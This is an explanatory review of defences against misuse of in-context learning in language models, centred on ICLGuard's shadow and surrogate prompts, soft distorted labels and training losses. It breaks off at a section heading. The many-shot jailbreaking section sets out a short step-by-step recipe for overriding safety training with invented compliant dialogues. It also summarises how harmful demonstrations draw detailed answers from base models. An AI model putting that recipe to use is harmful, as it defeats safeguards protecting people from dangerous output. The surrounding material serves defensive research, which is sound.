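# Defences against the misuse of in-context learning in language models, and how attackers' prompts weaken them

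## What in-context learning is and how it can be misused

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. To sort or translate sentences, a user writes a few solved cases, adds an unsolved one and lets the model continue the text. Researchers began to study ICL widely after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and it has removed much of the need to collect a dataset and retrain a model for every new task. It also lets people run tasks that the model's owner forbids, or draw out answers that safety training should block. One family of defences trains the model on simulated prompts of this kind so that it stops learning from them. Attackers respond by rewriting their prompts, and how much they gain depends on what information the model uses from the examples.

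A small sentiment prompt has all the parts:

> Quarterly profit rose to a record. Sentiment: positive
>
> The company will close two factories. Sentiment: negative
>
> Orders doubled in the spring. Sentiment:

Each solved line is a demonstration, or shot. The template is the fixed wording that joins a sentence to its answer, here "Sentiment:". The label set is the words the model may choose between, here "positive" and "negative". A user can change any of these and keep the same task. For example, the template could be "The sentiment of the text is", and the labels could be "good" and "terrible".

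The model reads the prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a posterior, which is a probability for every possible next token. For LLaMA, a model family from Meta, that means 32,000 numbers. A user who wants a classification needs only a few of them. Si, Backes and Zhang (2024), in *ICLGuard*, write the prediction rule as

argmax over y in C of P(y | d, x)

where d is the string of demonstrations (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ), x is the new input and C is the label set. Suppose the posterior gives 0.30 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative" and the rest to other words. The answer is "positive". It would still be "positive" at 0.003 against 0.001, although a model writing freely would then almost certainly print some other word. Only the ranking inside C counts, so a user who can read the posterior can get an answer out of a model that never states one.

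The same format works for free text. When Si and colleagues had LLaMA-13B translate English into German, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 7.17 with an instruction alone to 18.24 with 16 demonstrations.

### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a model can use the examples in a prompt. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the examples and applies what it learned in pretraining, its long initial training on general text. For instance, it may already know how to judge sentiment and need the examples only to recognise that the user wants sentiment judged. In task learning, the model works out a new mapping from inputs to labels from the examples.

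Under pure recognition, the pairing of inputs with labels carries no information:

p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Somebody could shuffle the labels among the demonstrations and the model would answer just as well.

Pan and colleagues tested this by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets, on models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families. The baseline used correct labels and natural wording. In a second condition, they drew each demonstration's label at random from the label set, so the model could rely only on recognising the task. In a third, they removed any wording that hinted at the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt, so that a model had to learn the mapping from inputs to labels to succeed.

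Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, but it was well above chance. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points when given eight examples. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with these meaningless labels as with correct, natural ones, but LLaMA-65B did not. The gains were smaller on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment.

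A defence has to block both task recognition, where the model identifies a task it already knows, and task learning, where it picks up a new one from the demonstrations. Almost any model recognises sentiment analysis, so a user may need demonstrations for little more than showing the format. If a task uses private labels, the model has to learn what they mean from the input-label pairs in the prompt. Training a model to fail on one familiar wording may stop it recognising that wording but leave task learning intact, in which case a user could still teach it the task with new labels.

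Task recognition and task learning also seem to rely on different parts of the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, in several models. Task-recognition heads push the model's internal state towards the directions that represent the label words, while task-learning heads rotate it among those directions towards the correct label. Induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed, are a well-known mechanical explanation of ICL. They overlapped far more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with weaker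 ICL.

Recognition and learning are harder to tell apart than their names suggest. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent learning might be a subtler form of recognition, in which the model matches an abstract pattern to a concept it already has. They also tested only classification, so applying the distinction to jailbreaks, where the model writes whole answers, is an inference.

### Three kinds of misuse

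A user may use in-context learning to run a forbidden task on forbidden data. Si and colleagues give the examples of teenagers working with adult material, users processing copyrighted or sensitive text, and users judging the sentiment of a particular political group's tweets where this is banned. Such a prompt can look harmless because its demonstrations are ordinary sentences with accurate labels. The misuse lies in which data the user chooses and what they do with it.

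A user may also supply harmful demonstrations to override safety training. Anil, Durmus and colleagues describe the best-known version of this attack, many-shot jailbreaking, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024). The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, such as how to pick locks, and puts the real question at the end. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. The evidence is that the attack and performance on harmless tasks both improve with added examples along the same type of curve, a power law. Anil and colleagues call this "some evidence" of a shared mechanism, which seems about right, since two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons. If the mechanism is shared, though, a defence that weakens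 the attack may also weaken the ability that honest users rely on.

Harmful demonstrations also work on models that have had no safety training. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied base models, which have only been pretrained and follow instructions poorly. Some people had taken this weakness for a safeguard. The researchers put handcrafted harmful demonstrations before 240 malicious questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factuality, depth and detail. LLaMA2-7B averaged 3.05 with the bare question and 4.30 with the demonstrations, and scores levelled off at three demonstrations. The average is an imprecise measure of risk, because clear and factually sound answers can raise it even when they hardly obey the malicious request. For this reason, one comparison method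 on the 70B model averaged 3.29 despite scoring only 1.22 for relevance. But the demonstrations also raised depth and detail, which a malicious user would want.

In the remaining kind of misuse, a third party slips poisoned demonstrations into an honest user's prompt, for instance through a shared collection of examples, and the model then gives that user wrong or harmful output. Protecting an honest user from bad examples is a different problem from stopping a dishonest user, and the defences below mainly address forbidden tasks and harmful demonstrations.

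### What each attacker can see and do

ICLGuard assumes a model owner and a set of users, some of them malicious, who can all query the model freely and read the full posterior. This favours the attacker, since not every commercial service reveals so much. Anil and colleagues, for example, had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because they could not read the probabilities they needed. It is still the right assumption for a strict test, because a user with the posterior can apply the ranking rule even when the model prints nonsense.

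The owner knows much less about the attack. Si and colleagues assume that the owner has one basic template, one default label set and a small sample of the target data, the data on which ICL should fail, taken from usage logs or supplied by whoever asked for the ban. The owner uses these to build training prompts and fine-tune a small module on top of the frozen model. Malicious users may choose any other template, labels or number of examples. The owner must make ICL fail on the target data without affecting anything else, including ICL on other data and ordinary prompts. This assumes that the owner hosts the model, since anyone with the original weights could run them without the added module.

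The many-shot attacker needs neither the weights nor the posterior, only a long prompt. Anil and colleagues used probabilities to measure the attack, but an attacker can simply read the reply. The recipe is short:

1. Collect hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no training to refuse, and they note that open-source models of this sort exist.
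2. Shuffle the pairs and format them as a dialogue between a user and the assistant.
3. Add the question that the attacker wants answered and send everything as a single query.

The basic version required API access, because consumer sites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue history.

The growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, made the attack practical. Anil and colleagues put it at about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 and at up to 10 million after that year's advances. Their longest attacks used nearly 70,000 tokens. On Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, the attack failed with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but the attack's requirements have not become any harder to meet.

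A model owner who uses ICLGuard must specify the forbidden data in advance but cannot predict how a prompt will be worded. A developer who trains a model against many-shot jailbreaking knows roughly what the prompt will look like, but not its topic or length.

### Deciding which data a model may process

ICLGuard's aim comes from earlier work on image classifiers. Model owners used to focus on controlling who could run a valuable model, for example by encrypting its weights with a secret key. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) objected that a key holder could still run the model on any data. They proposed controlling which data the model works on, which they called applicability authorization. Their example is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults' data and wants to keep teenagers from using it.

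Ordinary training tries to make a model generalise, and non-transferable learning does the reverse outside a chosen domain. The owner takes a source domain, where the model should work, and an auxiliary domain, where it should fail, and minimises

L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis)

L_S is the model's error on the source data and L_A is its error on the auxiliary data. Because of the minus sign, training lowers L_S and raises L_A. α is a scaling factor, and the cap β stops the push to raise L_A from dominating training. L_dis measures the distance between the model's internal representations of the two domains. Without it, training might change only the final classifying layer, and an unauthorised user could restore the accuracy with a few labelled examples.

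Wang and colleagues authorised particular data by stamping the permitted images with a faint pixel pattern. The stamped images formed the source domain. The auxiliary domain contained the same images without the stamp, along with artificially generated neighbours with and without it. A model authorised for stamped images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, classified 98.5% of them correctly and averaged 13.0% on everything else, where guessing would give about 10%. The restriction was weakest for a model authorised for MNIST-M, which sets the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds. That model still classified 42.7% of stamped MNIST digits correctly, which is unsurprising because the two datasets contain the same digits.

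Wang and colleagues worked only with images and left restricting a language model to certain tasks for future work. A later survey, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), lists protection against harmful fine-tuning among the method's applications. Si and colleagues applied the idea to ICL but reversed the default. The image method makes the model fail everywhere except in one domain the owner permits, whereas their method, ICLGuard, keeps the model working on everything except data the owner forbids. A general-purpose model could hardly do without that reversal, but it means that any data or wording the owner fails to anticipate stays permitted.

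### Why filtering the pretraining data does not settle the matter

Removing dangerous text before training can prevent some misuse, because a prompt cannot make a model reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text related to biological threats still lacked knowledge of those threats after later tampering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted material. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning text as a model trained with filtering alone. Filtering is expensive and error-prone, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

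Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and nobody set ICL, or learning from examples in the prompt, as an objective. Si and colleagues ask how an owner can regulate an ability that no one deliberately trained. They add that the data people use in ICL are not in the training set either. This second claim is less certain, since they later suspect that news articles in one of their test sets resemble the pretraining text of two of their models. The claim about the ability is better supported. Pan and colleagues cite work that traces ICL to general properties of natural language, such as words appearing in bursts and having several meanings. No filter could remove those properties and leave a usable corpus. The abstract-label experiments also support the claim, because large models learned mappings that had never occurred in their pretraining data.

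Filtering is also less effective at limiting a model's behaviour than its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering did not seem to give durable protection against toxic output or attempts to comply with harmful requests, and attackers use harmful demonstrations to get that compliance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) raises a related difficulty with dual-use information, where the developer cares more about what the model does for a given user than about what it could do. It still describes filtering as the safer option because the safeguards added after pretraining are so weak.

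A model can also use whatever the user pastes into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (2024) points out that a prompt can reintroduce knowledge that a developer has removed, after which the model can behave as if it had never lost it. The paper concludes that even if removal were perfect, content would still need to be filtered when people use the model. An owner who wants the model to fail at judging the sentiment of one political group's tweets has an even harder problem, because the tweets may be newer than the model, they arrive with the prompt, and the task requires only ordinary English.

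## Building the simulated prompts used for training

Filtering leaves in-context learning in place, so an owner has to train the finished model to respond differently to particular prompts, and needs prompts for that training. Si and colleagues build three collections for ICLGuard. The shadow ICL dataset holds simulated in-context prompts made from the target data, each with a distorted answer. The surrogate ICL dataset holds simulated prompts made from other text, each with the original model's own answer. Training on the third collection, a set of plain sentences without demonstrations, protects ordinary use. Each collection has its own training loss. Most of the experiments on data choice use FP as the target dataset, which contains sentences from financial news that annotators marked as positive, negative or neutral.

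### The shadow set

The owner starts with 100 labelled sentences from the target data and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 16 sentences with their labels and join them into one block of demonstrations, using the template "Label:".
2. Repeat the draw until there are 40 different blocks.
3. Place each of the 100 sentences, without its label, after each of the 40 blocks.

If dᵢ is a block and xⱼ a sentence, the prompts are

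zᵢⱼ = (dᵢ, xⱼ), with i = 1, …, 40 and j = 1, …, 100

which makes 40 × 100 = 4,000 prompts. An owner who can find only 100 forbidden sentences in a usage log still gets thousands of training prompts out of them.

The prompts are less varied than that number suggests, because they reuse the same 100 sentences. If the owner draws the demonstrations from those sentences, as the description implies, each block contains 16 of them. Unless the owner removes the overlaps, 16 × 40 = 640 prompts end with a sentence that already appears earlier in the prompt with its correct label. The model could answer those by copying the label, so they give it little practice against a user who teaches it the task with new examples.

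How similar the demonstrations are to the test item can also matter. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied in-context fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts with labelled examples to make it better at using them, the opposite of ICLGuard's aim. It tested four open-source models on eight test sets in translation, database queries and semantic parsing (turning sentences into formal code). Models trained on randomly chosen examples gained little when a later prompt contained examples similar to the test item. Models trained on similar examples did worse when no similar ones were available, and they copied labels more. Training on a mix of similar and unrelated examples fixed both problems.

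ICLGuard draws its demonstrations at random. A malicious user could instead search a collection of financial news for the sentences most similar to the one being classified, and the shadow set would contain few prompts of that kind. It is unclear whether this would help the user, because a model that learns to ignore examples may not generalise the way one that learns to use them does. Si and colleagues did not settle this, because they also drew their test demonstrations at random and kept the draw with the highest accuracy.

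### Distorting the answer

Each shadow prompt needs an answer for the model to learn. The original model reads the prompt and produces its posterior P. The owner sets the entries for the known label words to zero and leaves every other entry alone:

ŷᵢ = 0 if i is in C, and ŷᵢ = Pᵢ otherwise

where i is a position in the vocabulary and C is the label set. In LLaMA-13B, for example, "positive" has position 6374 and "negative" has position 8178. Si and colleagues call the result a soft distorted label. It is soft because it spreads probability over many words, whereas a one-hot label puts all of it on one.

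Suppose the prompt ends with "Orders doubled in the spring. Label:". With invented numbers, the possible targets look like this:

| Next word | Original posterior | Soft distorted label | Soft label rescaled to one | One-hot wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neutral | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0 |
| all other words | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0 |
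| Total | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The soft distorted label adds up to 0.10, so it is no longer a probability distribution, and the formula has no step that rescales it, though the code may. Si and colleagues built ICLGuard in PyTorch, a machine learning library. According to PyTorch's documentation, soft labels should sum to one, but the library does not check that they do.

If it doesn't, the effect is easy to work out. Training minimises the cross-entropy −Σ ŷᵢ log qᵢ, where q is the guarded model's posterior. Let S be the total of the target, here 0.10. Each word has a raw score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability, and the gradient for the logit of word i is

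S·qᵢ − ŷᵢ = S · (qᵢ − ŷᵢ / S)

The expression in brackets is the gradient for the rescaled target. Training without rescaling therefore aims at the same distribution, but with the gradient multiplied by S. A prompt on which the label words hold 90% of the probability gets a tenth of the normal weight, and one on which they hold half gets half the normal weight. The prompts on which the model gives label words the most probability thus count least, which seems the wrong way round. Omitting the rescaling would also tilt training towards preserving behaviour, because the surrogate answers do sum to one. The omission can't stop the defence from working, since ICLGuard still brings accuracy on FP down to about the level of guessing.

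A more basic worry is that driving every label word's probability towards zero may not hide which one ranks highest. Si and colleagues expect the objective to give every known label the same probability, and the gradient offers some support for this. Each label word has a target of zero, so its logit is pushed down by S·qᵢ, and the most probable label falls fastest. If training could move each logit separately in very small steps, it would add the same amount to the reciprocal of every label's weight (the exponential of its logit). Suppose "positive" and "negative" start at odds of 6 to 1, with reciprocals of 1 and 6. Adding 10 to both gives 11 and 16, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. Adding 100 gives odds of about 1.05 to 1. These steps never reverse the order, but they shrink the gap until small disturbances can decide which label ranks higher. A real network moves all its logits through shared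 weights, so this is a reason to expect near-ties but doesn't guarantee them.

Work on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular training text, builds similar targets but treats the unwanted word differently. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a fixed amount from the word's logit before converting all the logits into probabilities, so the target sums to one. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) removes the word entirely, as ICLGuard does, but rescales what remains. *Unilogit* (2025) gives the word a probability of one divided by the size of the vocabulary. This last approach could suit ICLGuard, because if every label word in LLaMA's 32,000-word vocabulary had a target of about 0.00003, the tie between label words would be part of the target instead of a hoped-for side effect of training.

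The table also shows that the soft label does not suppress words missing from the owner's list of labels. "Good" keeps its 0.04, which rescaling raises to 0.40. The same holds for any spelling of a label that has its own vocabulary entry, such as a capitalised "Positive", if the owner leaves it off the list. In principle, a user could rank these words instead of the official labels, although the one alternative label set that Si and colleagues tried on FP did not help the attacker.

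Translation has no label set to remove, so Si and colleagues instead suppress the first tokens of each correct German translation to prevent the model from starting the right answer. They describe setting the logits of these tokens to zero, which doesn't make their probabilities zero. Because logits can be negative, a token with a logit of zero may still be likely.

### Why a wrong label does more damage

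Si and colleagues expect that an owner who trained the model to give a particular incorrect label would change it too much. In the example, the soft label trains the model to stop predicting three words while keeping the relative odds of all the others. The one-hot label trains it to predict only "negative", which it had rated unlikely, and so discards the rest of what it had learned about how the text might continue. Also, if a task has two labels and the model reliably gives the wrong one, the user can recover the right answer by reversing it.

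Si and colleagues trained a comparison model on randomly chosen wrong labels. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 21% on FP, but also from 90% to 26% on AGnews, a set of news articles to sort by topic. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 608 from about 31 on FP and became infinite on two other datasets. With ICLGuard, it rose by 0.02. Si and colleagues take these results as evidence that the soft label is needed.

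The comparison mixes several differences, however. The model trained on wrong labels had no surrogate set and no plain sentences to hold it in place, and the researchers had also compressed its weights to four bits each. A closer match is the version of ICLGuard that they trained on the shadow set alone:

| Change from the original model | Wrong labels | Soft labels, shadow set only |
|---|---|---|
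| Perplexity on FP | +608.5 | +24.1 |
| Accuracy on SST-2 (film reviews) | −11 points | −34 points |
| Accuracy on TREC (types of question) | −11 points | −38 points |
| Accuracy on AGnews | −64 points | −67 points |

On this evidence, soft labels do much less harm to the model's ability to predict text, but they do not protect in-context learning on other data, so the surrogate set has to provide that protection. On SST-2 and TREC, soft labels even did worse.

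Training towards a fixed soft target is also more stable than pushing the model away from the right answer without specifying a replacement, because the training can stop once the model matches the target. The image method that inspired ICLGuard needed its cap because it had no such stopping point. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-Neo, a small language model, measuring how easily memorised text could be extracted and using MAUVE to score the quality of generated text. The original model scored 0.202 for extraction and 0.718 on MAUVE. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the unwanted text, cut extraction to 0.092 but also cut MAUVE to 0.119. UNDIAL cut extraction to 0.111 and kept MAUVE at 0.674. Even at ten times that strength, UNDIAL scored 0.437 on MAUVE. These experiments dealt with memorised text rather than demonstrations, but the reason for the stability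 applies to both.

### Standing in for everything else

Non-target data is all data that the owner has not forbidden, and nobody can collect all of it. Yet training on the shadow set alone would damage the model's performance on non-target data, as the table shows. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) describes the general problem that fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples on tasks that the fine-tuning did not include.

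Si and colleagues instead use text from the original model, so the owner needs no outside data. They sample 100 texts and assemble them into blocks of 16 demonstrations, as for the shadow set. The texts have no labels, so the owner assigns labels at random, without annotators. The guarded model is trained to reproduce the original model's posterior for each prompt, with nothing removed.

The random labels may limit what this can protect. As in Pan and colleagues' random-label condition, there is no mapping to learn, so working out the labels from the examples never helps the guarded model during training. Matching the original model's full posterior on thousands of such prompts could still preserve the learning mechanism, since the guarded model must react to each odd set of labels just as the original did. But the datasets that Si and colleagues used for testing have familiar labels such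 as "positive" and "Sports", which a model can largely handle by recognising the task rather than learning it from the examples.

In a simplified mathematical model of attention, Lee and colleagues found that adding a loss on few-shot prompts improved in-context learning mainly on the task those prompts came from, and weakened it on tasks not used in training. ICLGuard only requires the model to keep its old answers, which is less demanding than learning new ones. Still, the surrogate set probably gives the most protection to data that resembles it.

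The remaining collection consists of plain sentences with no demonstrations and no label to predict. Training keeps the guarded model's internal representations of these sentences close to the original model's.

### Choosing better surrogate text

When FP is the target and the surrogate text is randomly sampled, accuracy on SST-2 drops from 93% to 80%. Both datasets concern sentiment and share the labels "positive" and "negative", so some spillover is unsurprising. Si and colleagues tested whether better surrogate text would reduce it.

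In one experiment, replacing the sampled text with real sentences from SST-2 eliminated the 13-point loss. Accuracy on the other datasets hardly changed, which fits the expectation that surrogate text mainly protects data similar to it. An owner who already knows which neighbouring dataset matters could use this approach. For other owners, the result is an upper limit, because the method assumes that non-target data are unavailable.

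They also filtered the model's own samples, keeping only texts that differed enough from the target data and from each other. One filter allowed at most 10% overlap in tokens. The others measured distance between representations, either from MiniLM, a small model for comparing sentences, or from LLaMA itself. For MiniLM they averaged the representations of all the tokens. LLaMA reads from left to right, so they took the last token, the only one computed with the whole sentence in view. Each model supplied two filters, one using cosine similarity (the angle between two representations) and one using Euclidean distance. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

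| Surrogate text | FP (target) | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | −49 | −13 | −2 | −8 |
| Real SST-2 sentences | −62 | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Low token overlap | −50 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniLM, cosine | −66 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| MiniLM, Euclidean | −65 | −9 | −1 | 0 |
| LLaMA, cosine | −49 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaMA, Euclidean | −63 | −24 | −6 | −4 |

Si and colleagues' conclusion that more distant surrogate text works better is too strong as a general rule. Each test set has 100 items, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about four points, and the MiniLM filters' gain of three or four points on SST-2 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that filtering removes the eight-point loss on AGnews is somewhat firmer, since three of the filters achieve this along with LLaMA's cosine version. But LLaMA's cosine filter reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 43%, by far the largest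 effect in the table. This may be because the last token's representation serves to predict the next word, so two texts can be far apart by this measure without differing much in subject or tone.

Owners also face a trade-off in how close surrogate text should be to the target data. Distant text avoids teaching the model contradictory lessons about similar sentences, but closer text shows it where the forbidden data end, and SST-2 is near that boundary. Real SST-2 sentences did best on SST-2 even though they share FP's task and labels, so distance alone cannot explain how well surrogate text works.

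### More demonstrations and more samples

Increasing the number of demonstration blocks helped more than any of the filters. Going from 10 blocks to 80 raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on SST-2 and from 60% to 70% on TREC. At 80 blocks, the accuracy loss on SST-2 was down to three points, without any real SST-2 text. Ten blocks were enough to disable in-context learning on FP, but the effect weakened at 20, which Si and colleagues attribute to the general instability of in-context learning.

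More blocks may help the model tell SST-2 from FP, but the experiment also changed the amount of data. With 100 target sentences, 10 blocks give 1,000 shadow prompts and 80 give 8,000. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, one would have to fix the number of prompts and change only how many different blocks they use. The distinction matters little to an owner, because assembling new blocks takes only computing time.

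Drawing either 200 or 400 text samples from the model, instead of 100, lowered accuracy on FP from 31% to 17% and slightly improved accuracy on TREC and AGnews.

An accuracy of 17% may not be better for the owner than 31%. FP has three labels, so uniform guessing gives about 33%, and a model well below that is not guessing uniformly. It may always choose a label that is rare in the test set, in which case its answers give the user no information. Or it may systematically avoid the right label, in which case its answers help the user rule one out. A table of which label the model gave for each true label would distinguish these cases, which accuracy alone cannot do.

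### What the simulation fixes in advance

The sentences and demonstration blocks vary across the shadow set, but every prompt has the same template, the same label set and 16 demonstrations. The answer is distorted at only one point, the word after the last "Label:". No training prompt ends with "The sentiment is", offers "good" and "terrible" as answers, or contains only four demonstrations. The guard holds on such prompts only if the training generalises to them.

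Si and colleagues chose this restriction on purpose. It makes the test stricter, because any other template or label set an attacker tries is new to the guarded model. A real owner doesn't have to follow it, and could write a dozen templates, each a line of text, and pick one at random for each block without needing more target data. The owner could vary the number of demonstrations in the same way, though longer prompts take more computing time.

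Labels are harder to vary, since the formula removes only the words that the owner has listed. Hu and colleagues faced a similar problem with paraphrases of the text they wanted a model to forget. One version of their method removes the unwanted word along with the most probable words that together hold 90% of the probability, so nobody has to list them. In the invented example, "good" would still remain, because "positive", "neutral" and "negative" already account for that 90%. The method would remove synonyms only on prompts where the model gives the official labels less probability.

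## The training objectives and what they achieve

ICLGuard trains on all three collections together, with a separate loss for each. A loss is a number that measures error, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The disable loss makes in-context learning fail on the target data, and the maintenance loss keeps it working on everything else. The utility loss keeps the model's processing of plain text close to that of the original model.

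### Two losses on the model's answers

The disable and maintenance losses have the same form. Let q be the guarded model's posterior, ŷ the distorted answer for a shadow prompt and P the original model's posterior for a surrogate prompt. Then

L_D = −Σ ŷᵢ log qᵢ on shadow prompts

L_M = −Σ Pᵢ log qᵢ on surrogate prompts

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L_D falls as the guarded model moves probability away from the label words. L_M falls as the guarded model's answers approach those of the original.

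Si and colleagues write these two terms as log-likelihoods to maximise and the utility loss as a distance to minimise, then add all three. Read literally, minimising the sum would push the guarded model away from both sets of answers, and maximising it would push its internal representations away from the original's. Their description of the training loop resolves this by using cross-entropy in place of both log-likelihoods. With the minus signs above, training can minimise the whole sum.

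The maintenance loss splits into two parts:

L_M = H(P) + KL(P ‖ q)

H(P) is the entropy of the original model's posterior, which training cannot change. KL(P ‖ q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / qᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two posteriors are identical. So the maintenance loss penalises any departure from the original model's answers on surrogate prompts.

The same divergence helps explain why a model's own samples are useful for this. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, let a model generate text with no prompt and added the text to its fine-tuning data. Because the text comes from the original model, ordinary next-word training on it estimates the divergence between the old model and the new one. In tests on OLMo-1B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this limited forgetting better than adding text generated from prompts or a portion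 of the pretraining data. The tests measured reasoning and performance without examples, but not in-context learning. ICLGuard also puts its samples into prompts with invented labels, so the result supports using the model's own text more than it supports ICLGuard's way of using that text.

### One loss on the model's internal state

For the utility loss, training runs each plain sentence through both the original and the guarded model. It takes the vector that represents each token at every second layer, scales the vector to length one and joins all the vectors from each model into one long list. The loss is the distance between the two lists:

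L_U = ‖h′ − h‖₂

where h′ comes from the guarded model and h from the original. Si and colleagues could have trained the model to predict the next word of these sentences instead, but they feared that it would overfit such a small set.

The utility loss is a tight constraint because it covers every token and half the layers, while the other two losses depend only on the posterior at the end of the prompt. It also penalises changes that don't affect the output, since two networks can give the same answer through different internal computations. The vectors are scaled, so only their directions matter. If N vectors each turn by a small angle θ, the loss is about θ√N, so long sentences count for somewhat more than short ones.

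The total loss is the unweighted sum L = L_D + L_M + L_U. This leaves the owner less to tune, but equal weights may not suit another model or dataset.

### Training a small added module

For the module attached to the frozen model, Si and colleagues mainly use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which adds a correction to a weight matrix W₀:

output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, here 8. In LLaMA-13B, an attention matrix is 5,120 by 5,120 and has about 26 million weights. A and B together have 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 weights, about 0.3% as many.

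Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of shadow prompts and compute L_D.
2. Draw a batch of surrogate prompts and compute L_M.
3. Run a batch of plain sentences through both models and compute L_U.
4. Add the losses and update A and B, leaving W₀ alone.

Si and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with a batch size of four and a learning rate of 0.0001. They found that training for longer did not help. If each epoch covers all 4,000 shadow prompts, training takes 1,000 updates per epoch and 20,000 in total. An owner can keep several modules for different policies and attach whichever one applies.

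Si and colleagues describe LoRA as acting on the query, key and value matrices, which together determine what information each token takes from the others. The choice of matrix may affect the side effects. In the simplified attention model that Lee and colleagues analysed, fine-tuning all the attention parameters could harm in-context learning, while changing only the value matrix preserved it. Si and colleagues did not compare matrices. The effect of applying LoRA only to the value matrix is hard to predict here, because the guard has to damage in-context learning on some data.

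### Accuracy on the owner's own template

The main test uses the same template, labels and number of demonstrations as the training, with 100 test sentences from each dataset. Si and colleagues made each dataset the target in turn. Accuracy on LLaMA-13B, in per cent, was:

| Data switched off | FP | SST-2 | TREC | AGnews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 93 | 70 | 90 |
| FP | 31 | 80 | 68 | 82 |
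| SST-2 | 71 | 41 | 68 | 88 |
| TREC | 76 | 93 | 13 | 89 |
| AGnews | 62 | 92 | 71 | 21 |

The method works against a user who copies the owner's format. Accuracy on every target falls to about the level of guessing or below, while most of the other scores barely change. When TREC is the target, for example, no other dataset loses more than four points.

The side effects are concentrated among similar datasets. Switching off FP lowers the score on SST-2 by 13 points, and switching off SST-2 lowers the score on FP by nine. Si and colleagues attribute this to the overlapping labels, but the prompts may not have used "positive" and "negative" for both datasets. Their appendix lists the default labels as "negative", "neutral" and "positive" for FP, and "terrible", "good" and "neutral" for SST-2. If the experiments used those defaults, the datasets shared only the label "neutral", and the shared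 task of judging sentiment is a better explanation.

Switching off AGnews lowers the FP score by 18 points, the largest side effect in the table and one that Si and colleagues do not discuss. The two datasets have different tasks and labels, but both consist of news, and one AGnews category is business. With 100 test sentences, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance, though the nine-point loss on FP could be. So the guard seems to affect datasets with similar subjects as well as those with similar tasks. This is a problem for an owner who wants to forbid one political group's tweets and leave other political text alone.

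Work on unlearning has found the same pattern, using better tests for it. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) wrote harmless questions close to the dangerous topics that a model was supposed to forget. Removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge from the chat model Zephyr-7B with a method called RMU lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by only one point. But accuracy on the harmless cybersecurity questions, which a human expert had checked for relevance, correctness and safety, fell from 96% to 46%. ICLGuard's evaluation uses three other datasets for each target, but none was written to cover material just outside the ban, so it may miss this kind of damage.

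The defence affects plain text much less. After it switches off FP, perplexity hardly changes on FP sentences and stays at about 27.6 on Lambada, a set of narrative passages. The largest change on any target is a rise of 2.9 on SST-2, whose original perplexity is 405. (Si and colleagues define the change as original minus guarded but print guarded minus original, so a plus sign in their tables means that the guarded model predicts worse.) These results show only that the guarded model still predicts text well. Si and colleagues report no test of whether it answers questions or follows instructions as before.

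### What each loss contributes

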